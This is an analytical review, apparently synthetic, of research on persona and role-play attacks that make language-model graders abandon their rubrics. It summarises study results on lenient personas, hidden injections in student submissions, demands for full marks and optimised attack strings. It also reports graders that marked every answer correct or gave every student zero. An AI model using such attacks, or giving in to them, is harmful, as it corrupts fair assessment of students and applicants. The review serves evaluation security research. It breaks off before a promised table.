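# Persona and role-play overrides of grading instructions in language-model evaluators

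## What is a persona override of an evaluator?

Large language models now mark essays and code, score the outputs of other models and help to assess grant applications. A model doing this job is called an evaluator, or "LLM judge". The operator (whoever runs the system) gives it instructions that usually include a rubric (a list of criteria with marks for each). A persona override occurs when later text gives the model another character to play, such as a very lenient teacher, and the model stops applying its original grading instructions as a result.

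A persona can change an evaluator's scores without overriding its grading instructions. In a leniency shift, for example, a model playing a lenient teacher may mark everything somewhat higher but still use the rubric to tell strong work from weak. An override occurs only with displacement, when the model stops using the rubric and the score no longer depends on the quality of the work.

### One grading call

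*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM judge as a function, R = P_θ(X, C), where X is the work to be graded, C is the context (instructions, criteria and perhaps some worked examples), P_θ is the model with parameters θ, and R is the result. The judge gives a single item an assessment such as a score, compares two items, and ranks three or more. The parameters stay fixed during grading, so the judge gets the particular rubric only from the text of C.

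In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) used a 100-mark rubric to grade students' programs: 10 marks for program format, 15 for time complexity, 15 for space complexity, 30 for correctness on general cases and 30 for correctness on edge cases. In a typical call, the operator's software sends the model two messages. The system prompt contains the operator's instructions, here the rubric and the output format, and the user turn contains the assignment and the student's program. The model then generates a reply, which in this study had to consist of five sub-scores with no explanation, and the software extracts the marks.

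A wrong recorded score is weak evidence, taken alone, that the model abandoned its rubric, because the software that extracts the score from the reply may have taken the wrong number. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, attacked a judge whose software took the first bracketed number in the reply as the score. If the judge quoted a number from the attacker's text before giving its own low score, the software recorded the attacker's number. When Gros and Gleave repeated their search for attacks with software that took the last number, the average success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the simplest prompt layout fell from 81% to 1%.

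The rubric is not always in the system prompt. Gros and Gleave point out that the reference software for MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbot answers, sends a generic one-line system message and puts the judging instructions in the user turn, next to the answer being judged. Arena-Hard, a test in which the judge compares two answers, puts its instructions in the system prompt. An experiment that uses MT-Bench's layout cannot show whether a persona overrides grading instructions in the system prompt, because that system prompt contains none.

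### Two meanings of "role"

A message role is the label that marks a message as system, user, assistant or tool. The application sets this label, not the model, as OpenAI (2024) specified in an early version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. "Role" can also mean a character someone plays, for which "persona" is the clearer word. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* includes an example with both, in which a developer message tells the model to play a maths tutor for a ninth-grade pupil. The message role is "developer", OpenAI's newer name for what most people still call "system", and the persona is the maths tutor.

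*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes message roles as markers of who is speaking and how much weight their words should have. Under the instruction hierarchy, system instructions outrank user instructions, which outrank tool outputs. A persona has no rank of its own. In principle, it has the authority of the message that introduces it, so if a user message introduces a lenient professor persona, a rubric in the system prompt should take precedence over it.

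Grading does not fit neatly into this scheme. The 2024 Model Spec uses the user label both for input from end users and as a catch-all for data the developer wants to supply. A student's essay should count only as data, but it usually arrives under the same label as a request. Gros and Gleave suspect that the labels are overloaded because they have to convey both where text came from and how far to trust it. Ye and colleagues stress that the model receives all of it as one continuous stream of text.

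### Where a persona can enter

The operator alone writes the system prompt, and many operators put a persona there on purpose. For instance, the grading template in *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) begins by assigning the model the role of an expert instructor. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) used system prompts to give small models six different personas, including a strict one and a lenient one, before asking whether answers were correct. These personas are not overrides in the strict sense, because they come from the operator, although the paper calls the prompts adversarial. Such an experiment can measure how much a persona influences the model when it has the operator's full authority.

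Whoever composes the request controls the user turn around the submission. In an automatic pipeline, that is again the operator's software, and a student cannot write there. When a teacher pastes an essay into a chat window and adds a message, the teacher controls the user turn and, as a legitimate user, can openly request a persona. The evaluator then has to decide which of two visible instructions ranks higher, rather than detect a hidden one.

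Someone who submits work to an evaluator normally controls only the submission itself. Li and colleagues built their study around that limit, assuming a student who submits an answer once, sees only the final score, and doesn't know the model, the system prompt, or the rubric. *How to Trick Your AI TA* likewise confines its attacks to the student's submitted code. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) similarly treats a funding application as a document from a third party who may be an adversary.

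### Persona, open order, injection

A direct jailbreak openly orders the evaluator to drop its instructions or award a particular mark, with no character or story. A persona override works through a character. "Prompt injection" means instructions that someone has hidden in material the model was supposed to treat only as data, so it describes where the text is, while the other two terms describe what it contains.

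The categories therefore overlap. A lenient persona inside a student's essay is a prompt injection, and so is a bare order for full marks in the same place. Neither is an injection when a teacher types it into the chat window. Ye and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any case in which low-ranking text usurps the authority of a higher-ranking role, so their definition includes a user message that imitates a system prompt, even though the message isn't hidden in a document. Security researchers also call an injection "indirect" when the instructions come from third-party content. The "direct" in "direct jailbreak" is unrelated and means only that the order is stated openly.

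A single attack text can also combine a persona with an order, which is a more serious problem for interpreting the results. One of the five hand-written attacks in Li and colleagues' study tells the grader to act as a lenient instructor and states that this instructor gives full credit whether or not the answer is right. Sahoo and colleagues describe their role-play attack as a persona that puts encouragement before strict grading, but the sample they print also contains an explicit demand for full marks, nearly the same as the one in their sample of a plain order. A high success rate for such texts may come from the persona, the order, or both together. Separating these effects would require comparing a persona that doesn't mention the mark with the order alone.

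### From forbidden content to wrong marks

People used personas to attack chatbots before anyone used them on graders. In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023), Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues had chatbots impersonate characters with untrustworthy traits to get answers that safety training normally blocks. They distinguished this from the well-known "Do Anything Now" prompts, which told a model outright to ignore its restrictions. According to them, a chatbot with a persona gives the forbidden answer because it is staying in character, and the text contains less that looks like an attack.

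The earliest attacks on LLM judges in the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues date from 2024. They used phrases or injected instructions that researchers had optimised by computer, and did not involve a persona. By the end of 2025, Sahoo and colleagues had adapted more than twenty jailbreak techniques, including role play, for use against LLMs that grade student code.

Attackers first used persona overrides on chatbots to get prohibited text, such as instructions for a crime, which a reader can recognise as harmful without knowing anything else. They now also use them on evaluators to get undeserved marks. A mark of 90 is an ordinary output, so a reader can tell that it is wrong only by looking at the work that received it.

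### Two measures and their reference scores

Any measure of such an attack thus needs a score to compare against. Write s for the score that a submission receives under attack, r for its reference score, t for the threshold that counts as success, and N for the number of attempts. The two usual measures are then:

Attack success rate = (number of attempts with s − r > t) / N

Score inflation = (sum of s − r over all attempts) / N

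Studies set r and t differently. For Li and colleagues, r is the score that the same grader gave the same answer without the attack, and t is zero, so any rise is a success. A one-point rise counts as much as a jump from no credit to full credit, even though an unstable grader might have produced it by chance. Their version of score inflation divides each rise by the question's score range, so that questions with different scales can be averaged together. For Sahoo and colleagues, r is the grade that the rubric warrants, and success requires an excess of more than 15%. Gros and Gleave use fixed outcomes instead. On a maths task, the attack succeeds if the judge declares a non-answer correct. On MT-Bench, it succeeds if the judge gives at least 5 out of 10, and on Arena-Hard, if the attacker's text wins outright against a reference answer.

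The choice of reference can change what a result means. When r is the true grade, the measurement includes the grader's usual harshness or generosity. In Sahoo and colleagues' study, one technique gives the grader false evidence that the code works. It was counted as a success in about 12% of attempts, but the average mark under it was about 12 points below the true grade. Ordinary grading error explains that pattern at least as well as the attack does.

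Models differ widely in how harshly they usually mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The harshest and the most generous differed by 219 points on average, although all twelve tracked the human scores about equally well, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Replacing a model with a newer version moved its average by as much as 133 points. A clean score from the same version of the same model is therefore the better reference for isolating the effect of an attack, while the true grade is better for measuring how wrong the final marks are.

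### The good-versus-bad test

Neither measure shows whether the evaluator is still using the rubric. In an invented example, a good program earns 80 on the 100-mark rubric above (9 for format, 12 and 12 for the two kinds of complexity, 27 for general cases and 20 for edge cases). A bad one earns 40 (9, 10, 10, 8 and 3). The table gives three possible outcomes when the same persona text is then added to both.

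| Outcome | Good program | Bad program | Gap | Score inflation | Success rate (any rise) | Success rate (rise above 15 marks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 80 | 40 | 40 | – | – | – |
| Leniency shift | 94 | 54 | 40 | 14 | 100% | 0% |
| Displacement, 74 for everyone | 74 | 74 | 0 | 14 | 50% | 50% |
| Displacement, full marks for everyone | 100 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

The leniency shift and the first displacement produce the same score inflation, 14 marks. But the evaluator is still grading under the leniency shift, while under the displacement it gives every program the same score and even takes 6 marks from the good one. The success rate doesn't reliably distinguish them either. If any rise counts as a success, the leniency shift looks like the worse failure, but a threshold of 15 marks reverses the order. Only the gap between the good and the bad program's scores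 separates the two cases, at 40 marks under the leniency shift and zero under the displacement.

Grading only bad work cannot settle the matter either. Suppose a more generous persona raises the bad program's score from 40 to 74 and the good one's from 80 to the maximum of 100. An experimenter who had submitted only the bad program would see 74, as in the first displacement. This limits what *How to Trick Your AI TA* can establish, because it deliberately used incorrect solutions. Gros and Gleave did check right and wrong answers in the maths task, and their judges told them apart almost perfectly in every prompt layout. But they ran that check without an attack, to make sure that the layouts themselves did not impair the judging. Their attack strings replaced an answer, so they never tested an attack on a good one.

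Educational measurement has a formal version of the distinction. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a standard model of human raters to LLM judges:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

The left side expresses how likely the judge is to give the next higher score rather than the current one. On the right, θ is the quality of the work, ρ the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τ the difficulty of that step up the scale. A leniency shift is a fall in ρ, which makes the next score easier to reach for every submission, while quality counts as much as before. The equation has no term for a judge that ignores the work, but multiplying θ by a factor *a* adds one, with *a* = 1 for normal grading and *a* = 0 for displacement.

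The multiplier *a* also helps with intermediate cases. In the example of the more generous persona, the gap shrank from 40 marks to 26. This may be entirely because the good program had only 20 marks left to gain before reaching the top of the scale. Or the persona may have weakened the rubric's effect without removing it, so that *a* is between 0 and 1. A second weak program, which scored 20 marks without the persona, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the limit of the scale is the whole reason, the two weak programs should stay about 20 marks apart, because neither is near the top. If the persona weakened the rubric's effect, their scores should also move closer together.

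## How far can a persona move an evaluator's grades?

Operators often give a grader a persona themselves, with no intent to cheat and usually without telling it to award a particular mark. If such a persona barely changes the marks despite having the operator's authority, then when a hostile role-play text does change them, the main cause is probably something else in the text, such as an open demand for a verdict.

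### Six personas for judging right and wrong

*SLMJury*, by Laddha and colleagues, tested personas on a task that leaves little room for generosity. Each judge saw a question, the reference answer and another language model's solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. The questions came from eight public test sets: three in mathematics, two in school science and three in general reasoning. Two models, one stronger than the other, supplied 64,824 solutions in total. Five small judges, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, assessed them without a persona and then under each of six: a strict academic reviewer, a lenient teacher, an industry professional, a logician, a safety auditor and a judge of helpfulness. Each judge did this twice, once with a limit of 10 tokens (words or parts of words), enough only for a verdict, and once with a limit of 8,192, which let it reason first.

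The persona was in the system prompt and the judging instructions came after it, so the persona ranked above them. When a user or a student introduces a persona, it ranks below the judging instructions. Here, the judging instructions required the model to consider only the final answer, while the lenient persona required it to give partial credit.

| Judge | Mode | No persona | Strict | Lenient | Lowest to highest, six personas |
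|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | one word | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% | 76.6–87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | reasoned | 83.7% | 78.3% | 81.3% | 78.3–84.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | one word | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% | 86.7–87.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | reasoned | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 75.7–87.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | one word | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 88.4–89.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | reasoned | 87.8% | 87.7% | 87.8% | 87.7–88.0% |
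| Phi-4 | one word | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.3% | 89.3–89.9% |
| Phi-4 | reasoned | 87.2% | 87.3% | 85.9% | 85.9–87.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | one word | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.3–89.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | reasoned | 87.9% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 87.8–88.2% |

The percentages are accuracy, the share of verdicts that matched an automatic check of the answer. Only two of the sixty persona runs lowered a judge's accuracy by more than ten points: the lenient teacher with Llama-3.1-8B, and the strict reviewer with Phi-4-mini when it reasoned before giving its verdict. Accuracy hardly changed for the two 14-billion-parameter judges, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, and all six personas slightly improved Qwen3-4B's one-word verdicts. Reasoning did not make the weaker judges less sensitive to personas. Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by about 1 point across the personas when it answered in one word and by almost 12 when it reasoned.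 Laddha and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives the persona more text to influence.

Accuracy is an awkward measure of leniency because it combines two kinds of mistake. A lenient judge accepts more wrong answers but may also reject fewer right ones, and the two changes can cancel out. Without a persona, Qwen3-14B got 10.5% of its one-word verdicts wrong. Among the best judges, about 60% to 65% of errors were acceptances of wrong answers. If Qwen3-14B's errors split the same way, it wrongly rejected right answers in roughly 4% of its verdicts. A lenient persona could then add at most about four percentage points of false acceptances without changing accuracy, and only if it removed almost exactly as many false rejections.

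The lenient persona may have made Llama-3.1-8B ignore the answers altogether (displacement) or only lowered its bar for accepting them (a leniency shift). Laddha and colleagues describe a lower bar, saying that the model began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, as if it were judging whether the student had made a reasonable attempt. But high accuracy in a test like this doesn't rule out displacement. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the two student models solved 95.5% and 82.5% of the problems, so a judge that called every solution correct would be right about 89% of the time. Telling the two explanations apart would require separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

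### Assessors with a point of view

A graded version of the same experiment comes from search-engine evaluation. Assessors compare search engines by labelling how relevant each retrieved document is to a query, and language models now do much of this labelling. Mohtadi and Mackenzie (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, used a standard judging prompt called UMBRELA as the baseline and changed it only by adding one sentence at the start that assigned the model a persona. The judges were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 with 70 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen-2.5 with 72 and 7 billion.

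Mohtadi and Mackenzie used five assessor roles: one who shared the searcher's concerns, a subject expert, one who cared above all about evidence, a professional search-quality rater, and an "orthogonal" assessor deliberately unrelated to the query. For a question about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, one orthogonal persona was a designer of nightclub interiors. Three of the roles were drawn from each of two persona collections, which made eight persona conditions in all. The queries were 54 mostly short, factual ones from DL20, a 2020 evaluation, and 86 longer, more open ones from RAG24, a 2024 evaluation. Every judge read the same summary of each document, about 80 tokens long, so differences in the labels could not come from differences in the text.

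The study measured agreement with the baseline using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa penalises larger differences between grades more heavily. The labels from Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini stayed close to the baseline, while those from the two small open models agreed with it much less. Most changes were small moves up or down the scale, and few documents went from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse.

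GPT-4o was an exception to the pattern that larger models' grades change less under a persona. Its agreement with its own baseline was moderate to high on DL20 and lower on RAG24, especially with the evidence checker and professional rater personas, which one might have expected to be the least disruptive. Its agreement with human assessors on RAG24 also fell under every persona, with an average drop in kappa of 0.07 to 0.12, and the persona versions agreed with the human labels better than the baseline did on only 13% to 26% of queries. On DL20, Llama-3.1-8B with a persona beat its baseline on at most 9% of queries. Larger models are steadier on the whole, but an operator can't infer from a model's size that a persona won't change its grades.

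Some personas also made the models' rankings of search engines agree less with human rankings. Mohtadi and Mackenzie ranked all the systems submitted to each evaluation by their scores and used Kendall's τ to compare the result with the ranking from human labels. If no systems tie, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2. For GPT-4o on RAG24, τ fell from 0.903 at baseline to 0.857 with the worst persona, so the share of pairs in the same order fell from about 95% to 93%. For Llama-3.1-8B on DL20, τ fell from 0.902 to as low as 0.627, and the share fell from 95% to 81%.

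The personas therefore mainly changed how strictly the larger models labelled documents. The systems' scores rose or fell roughly together, and under several personas on RAG24, the scores from GPT-4o's labels fell below those from human labels. A judge that ignored the documents could not have reproduced the human ranking this well. However, a similar ranking can hide many labelling mistakes, because each system's score averages labels over dozens of queries and many of the mistakes cancel out. Neighbouring systems can still change places. Under GPT-4o on RAG24, a persona moved a system by 1.8 places on average, but in one case by 17.

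### Lenient marks in the same order

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models mark two practical university exams, one in computer vision with 570 students and one in machine learning with 1,038. Two human graders had already marked every submission, so the models' marks could be compared with theirs. The models received the rubric, a reference solution and, at the start of the prompt, a short persona. The persona was neutral (strict but fair), lenient or one of several harsh versions.

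The table shows how far four commercial models' average marks were above or below the human average under the neutral and lenient personas. The difference between the two personas' figures is the score inflation.

| Grader | Computer vision exam (35 marks) | Inflation | Machine learning exam (about 65 marks) | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.8 to +0.8 | 1.6 | +1.2 to +3.5 | 2.3 |
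| GPT-5.5 | −1.7 to +1.1 | 2.8 | +1.2 to +5.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | −4.5 to +1.0 | 5.5 | −2.0 to +7.9 | 9.9 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | −1.8 to +4.0 | 5.8 | +6.0 to +17.8 | 11.8 |

The persona shifted each model's grades by a similar fraction of the scale on both exams: about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7% or 8% for GPT-5.5, 15% for GPT-5.4 and 17% or 18% for Flash-Lite. Its effect on fairness was less consistent because it depended on how harsh or lenient the grader already was. GPT-5.4 was too harsh on the computer vision exam, so the lenient persona brought its grades closer to the human marks. On the machine learning exam, the same persona nearly doubled GPT-5.4's average error.

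These graders still ranked students much as human graders did, at least where Habibullah and colleagues report rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 when the model puts the students in exactly the same order as the human graders. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the computer vision exam, it was 0.94 under both the neutral and the lenient persona. Replacing Flash-Lite's neutral persona with a strict one on the machine learning exam lowered its average mark by nearly 14 marks, but the correlation stayed at 0.88.

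This rules out displacement in those runs, but a correlation cannot show that the gap between good and bad work stayed the same size. If a persona halved every difference between students' marks, their order would stay the same. Sunkavalli also notes that such statistics, by construction, cannot detect severity, and reports an exploratory finding that a judge's severity varies with the quality of the essay. A persona may likewise be more generous to weak work than to strong work, which would bring their marks closer together without changing their order.

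A persona can move a weak model's grades much further. Habibullah and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, the model that lost ten points of accuracy under the lenient teacher in *SLMJury*. On a sample of 208 machine learning scripts, the human average was 30.9 marks and the model's average with the neutral persona was 40.5. The model's average error rose from 12.3 marks with the neutral persona to 29.2 with the lenient one. If nearly all of that error was over-marking, as expected from a lenient grader, the average award was about 60 out of 65. Most students would then have received close to full marks whatever they had written, which is at least near displacement. This is the most extreme effect of an openly assigned lenient persona in these studies.

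In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) used activation steering instead of a written persona during grading. They recorded a model's internal activity while it answered in character, for instance as a polite assistant, and subtracted its activity while it played the opposite character. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the trait. They added these numbers to the model's activity at a middle layer while it graded short school answers. The model therefore read no instruction to be kind or harsh, or to award marks, because of a persona.

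Wu and Henriksson had three models each grade 4,500 machine-written answers while steered towards seven traits, steered towards their opposites, and without steering. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering never moved the average score given by either Qwen3 model by more than 0.03. The average from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, rose by 0.23 when it was steered away from "evil" and fell by 0.10 when it was steered towards factuality. Scores mostly moved in the direction the trait suggests, with optimistic graders more generous and impolite ones harsher. Scores for English essays and reading questions varied two and a half to three times as much as those for science questions. For Qwen3-4B, the difference between the harshest and the most generous trait was 0.34 on an essay about censorship and 0.02 on a question about cell membranes, where the rubric left little to interpret.

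Wu and Henriksson describe the result as a general change in calibration, because no group of simulated students gained or lost much more than the others. That resembles a leniency shift. But the groups were defined by the students' simulated traits, not by the quality of their answers, so the comparison only indirectly tests whether the gap between grades for good and bad answers changed.

### The character or its orders?

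The strict persona in the exam study reduced grading accuracy far more than the lenient one. Besides presenting the model as a harsh teaching assistant, it ordered the model to give the lowest defensible score to anything incomplete or faulty and never to give partial credit for work that does not run. With this persona, 14 of 17 open models had an average error of at least 8 marks out of 35 on the computer vision exam, while two human graders differed by 2.6 marks on average.

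Habibullah and colleagues tested which part of the persona was responsible by keeping the harsh character and adding each order separately, then both together. The figures are average errors in marks. A grader that gives everyone zero has an error of 26.0, which is the average mark human graders gave.

| Grader | Neutral persona | Harsh character only | With the minimum-score order | With the partial-credit ban | With both |
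|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.5 | 9.4 | 15.6 | 12.9 | 20.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.7 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 8.5 | 23.5 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

The harsh character alone added less than two marks of error in all three models. The ban on partial credit was enough to make two of them give only zeros. A further test kept both orders but called the assistant fair instead of harsh, and Mistral-Small-24B still had an error of 25.1. In this experiment, at least, the orders had a much larger effect than the hostile description of the grader.

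The operator's instructions can hardly justify a zero for everyone, since some students had earned full marks from both human graders. The ban applied to code that does not run. The models saw each student's program as plain text, without its output, and could not run it, so a model that assumed the programs would fail could justify many low marks. But for one student with full marks from both human graders, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote an explanation that awarded 10 points item by item and then entered a score of 0 out of 12.

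The strict runs also show that the size of the error is a poor guide to what went wrong. GLM-4-32B had a smaller average error than Gemma-3-27B (9.7 marks against 11.6), but it gave 273 of the 570 students a zero on the first question, while Gemma-3-27B gave no zeros there. GLM-4-32B still gave many of those students marks on the next question, so it had not stopped grading altogether.

Measured against the gap between good and bad work, the strict persona's effect ranged from a shift in marks to complete displacement of the grading. Llama-3.1-8B showed complete displacement, giving all 570 students exactly zero. Mistral-Small-24B gave nearly all of them zero, and its few non-zero marks were unrelated to the human marks. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B gave 88% of students a total of zero, and its marks correlated only weakly with the human marks (0.25). GLM-4.5-Air gave 63% of students zero on the first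 question, and most of those students also got zero on the second, but its marks still had a correlation of 0.53 with the human marks. The commercial models were the least affected. GPT-5.5 lowered its average by 2.6 marks and Claude Opus 5 by 1.8, and each commercial model gave a total of zero to fewer than 1% of students.

How far a persona moves a model's grades can also vary from exam to exam. On the machine learning exam, with the same strict persona, Llama-3.1-8B again gave everyone zero, but Mistral-Small-24B gave zero to only 32% of students. Seven of the 17 open models became more accurate, because they had graded too generously before and the harsh instructions happened to correct for it.

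### Role-play that demands a false verdict

The best-known experiment with hostile role-play also centres on orders. In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make seven open models accept answers whether or not they were right. They used four sets of maths problems, from primary school to competition level, and SciEntsBank, a set of science questions with real student answers. The maths sets had no student answers, so 42 language models served as virtual students. The grader received the question, the reference solution and the answer in one prompt and had to say whether the answer was correct.

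The role-play attack added a short text that described the exchange as a game, with an instruction to treat the answer as correct whether or not it was. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared this with GCG, an established method that builds a string of 20 tokens by trial and error. At each of up to 500 steps, GCG uses the model's gradients (which measure how small changes in the input affect the output) to find replacement tokens that make the desired verdict more likely. The resulting string usually looks like nonsense. GCG requires access to the model's internals, whereas the role-play attack requires only ordinary language.

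An attack counted as successful if the reply contained the grade the attacker wanted. On average across the seven models, role-play succeeded in 38% to 49% of cases, depending on the set of questions, and the optimised strings in 15% to 28%. Success rates varied greatly between models.

| Grader | Role-play, lowest to highest of five sets | Optimised string, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (no instruction training) | 0.3–8.1% | 1.6–6.7% |
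| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9–81.0% | 8.4–22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 98.1–99.9% | 2.4–13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.4–54.3% | 14.7–39.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30.6–61.2% | 25.6–53.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 27.6–45.9% | 23.8–31.6% |
| InternLM2.5-7B-Chat | 23.7–29.4% | 15.5–24.8% |

Most of role-play's advantage comes from two models, the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5. Over all seven models and five sets, role-play succeeded in 45% of cases and the optimised strings in 19%. Without those two models, the figures are 30% and 23%, and on SciEntsBank the difference almost disappears (19% against 18%). The experiment shows that role-play can work extremely well on particular models, but it is much weaker evidence that role-play is the better attack on graders in general.

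Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the result for the two Qwen models to a greater tendency to comply with role-play prompts. The untuned Qwen2.5-7B fits this explanation, as it has had no training to follow instructions and the role-play prompts succeeded against it in under 9% of cases. But this low rate doesn't prove that the model is resistant to them. A model without such training may often fail to give a clear verdict, and an attack can't succeed if the reply doesn't contain the grade that counts as success. The optimised strings also did badly on this model, as they would if it were simply a poor grader.

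Judging success only by the grader's final reply can inflate the results for the other models too, because it counts wrong answers that the grader would have accepted without any attack. The paper's separate figures for the change in verdicts suggest that this matters. In one comparison on problems from the Chinese university entrance exam, role-play had a success rate of about 50%, but the share of wrong answers marked correct rose by a little over 35 percentage points.

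### What the success rates reveal about the gap

When a grader can only mark answers right or wrong, no answer can score higher than "correct", which limits the gap that the good-versus-bad test can find. If the grader accepts a share p of wrong answers under attack, its acceptance rate for right answers can be at most 1 − p higher. Attacks on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had success rates of 98% and more, so if the attacked answers were wrong, the gap is at most two percentage points. This grader had stopped distinguishing between right and wrong answers, so its result counts as displacement rather than leniency.

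The same calculation reveals little about the other models. A model that accepts 45% of wrong answers could still have a 55-point gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, or almost no gap if it also rejects many right ones. The average success rate also doesn't show whether the model became somewhat more lenient in every case or obeyed the order in some cases and graded normally in the others.

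There is one more clue in the paper's measure of how well an attack hides, the camouflage attack score. It combines the success rate with q, the grader's accuracy after the attack divided by its accuracy before, capped at 0.99. With the settings that Li, Zhou and colleagues chose, it reduces to:

camouflage score = √(success rate) / (π √(q(1 − q)))

The reported score and success rate are enough to solve for q. The formula is symmetrical, so each score has two solutions, q and 1 − q, and an attack that destroys the grader's accuracy can get as good a camouflage score as one that leaves it intact. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the higher solutions range from about 0.52 on one set of primary-school problems to 0.71 on the entrance exam. The grader therefore lost about 29% to 48% of its former accuracy, or more if the lower solution is the true one. A teacher who checked a sample of its verdicts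 would have a good chance of noticing.

Even where grades clearly shifted, it is uncertain whether a persona caused the shift. The role-play text sets up a pretence and openly orders a false verdict, but it names no character and describes no temperament, so it resembles a direct jailbreak as much as a lenient teacher. The persona that Sahoo and colleagues used against code graders has a name, but it also comes with an order to give full marks. In the exam study, a harsh character had little effect without orders, whereas the orders had a large effect even when the character was removed. If the same holds for generous personas, the demand for a false verdict may explain most of the shift in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's grades.

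The models in *GradingAttack* are also small and, by late 2026, old. The only evidence on a commercial system is a single successful conversation with ChatGPT in August 2025. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe a single grading prompt with no separate system prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether role-play can override a rubric that the operator sets in a higher-priority system prompt.

The main comparison also gave the attacker more access than a student normally has, because the role-play text was added to the grading prompt itself. In a separate test on the entrance-exam problems, Li, Zhou and colleagues put the text only in the student's answer. It succeeded in 15% to 30% of cases, compared with up to 49% when it was part of the prompt. The 49% figure matches the main result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the test was probably on that model. It is unknown whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct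 would have been harder to sway with text in a student's answer.

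## Does a persona succeed more often than a direct jailbreak?

In the largest experiment that tried both on the same graders, a lenient persona succeeded three and a half times as often as a bare demand for full marks. But the persona text also contained the demand, and in other studies a plain request without a persona was enough to control the verdict. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that adding a story to a demand for a high mark can make it much more effective.

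### Four attacks on a code grader

In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues compared role-play with optimised strings of nonsense rather than with a plain order, so their results can't settle the question. The main evidence comes from *How to Trick Your AI TA*, for which Sahoo and colleagues assembled about 25,000 altered student programs from four academic sources. Six models marked incorrect programs on the 100-mark rubric, and the results table covers 17 techniques. The study measures how far each score exceeds the program's true grade, which is based on human marking, and counts an attack as successful if the excess is more than 15%.

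Four of the techniques are directly relevant: a lenient persona, a false claim that the grading is part of a research project, a bare demand for full marks, and an order to ignore the earlier instructions. The table shows the success rate for each, with score inflation in brackets.

| Grader | Lenient persona | Research pretext | Bare demand | Order to ignore instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% (+65) | 81% (+56) | 9% (−4) | 11% (−11) |
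| Gemma 3 4B | 58% (+48) | 21% (+3) | 25% (+9) | 24% (+6) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 97% (+59) | 34% (+3) | 30% (−3) | 25% (+3) |
| Llama 3.1 | 94% (+44) | 39% (+3) | 31% (−5) | 20% (−10) |
| Llama 3.2 | 91% (+35) | 13% (−11) | 52% (+10) | 49% (+9) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 98% (+56) | 97% (+57) | 4% (−4) | 7% (−17) |
| **Mean** | **88.11% (+50.87)** | **47.49% (+18.58)** | **25.00% (+0.63)** | **22.95% (−3.43)** |

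The persona had the highest success rate on every model, from 58% on Gemma 3 4B to 98% on GPT-4.1 Mini. The other three techniques were much less consistent. The two plain orders succeeded least often on GPT-4.1 Mini, while the persona and the pretext succeeded most often on it. Llama 3.2 was the easiest model to move with a plain order and the hardest to move with the pretext. A model's resistance to plain orders therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to a persona or pretext.

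### One demand in three settings

The printed samples of the research pretext, the persona and the bare demand all contain nearly the same demand for full marks. If these samples are typical, the wording around the demand accounts for most of the difference between the 25% and 88% success rates.

It is harder to say which part of the wording made the difference. The bare demand is a single short comment, while the other two samples run to a dozen lines or more. The role-play sample also refers to a study, so it contains part of the research pretext as well as a character. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the pretext alone did as well as the persona, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash it came within 10 points. The persona added a lot only on the four open models, where the gain was between 37 and 78 points. For the two commercial models, almost any plausible reason for the demand may have been enough.

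Other techniques in the study also give the grader a new identity but did far worse. The next table sorts six techniques by what their printed samples contain.

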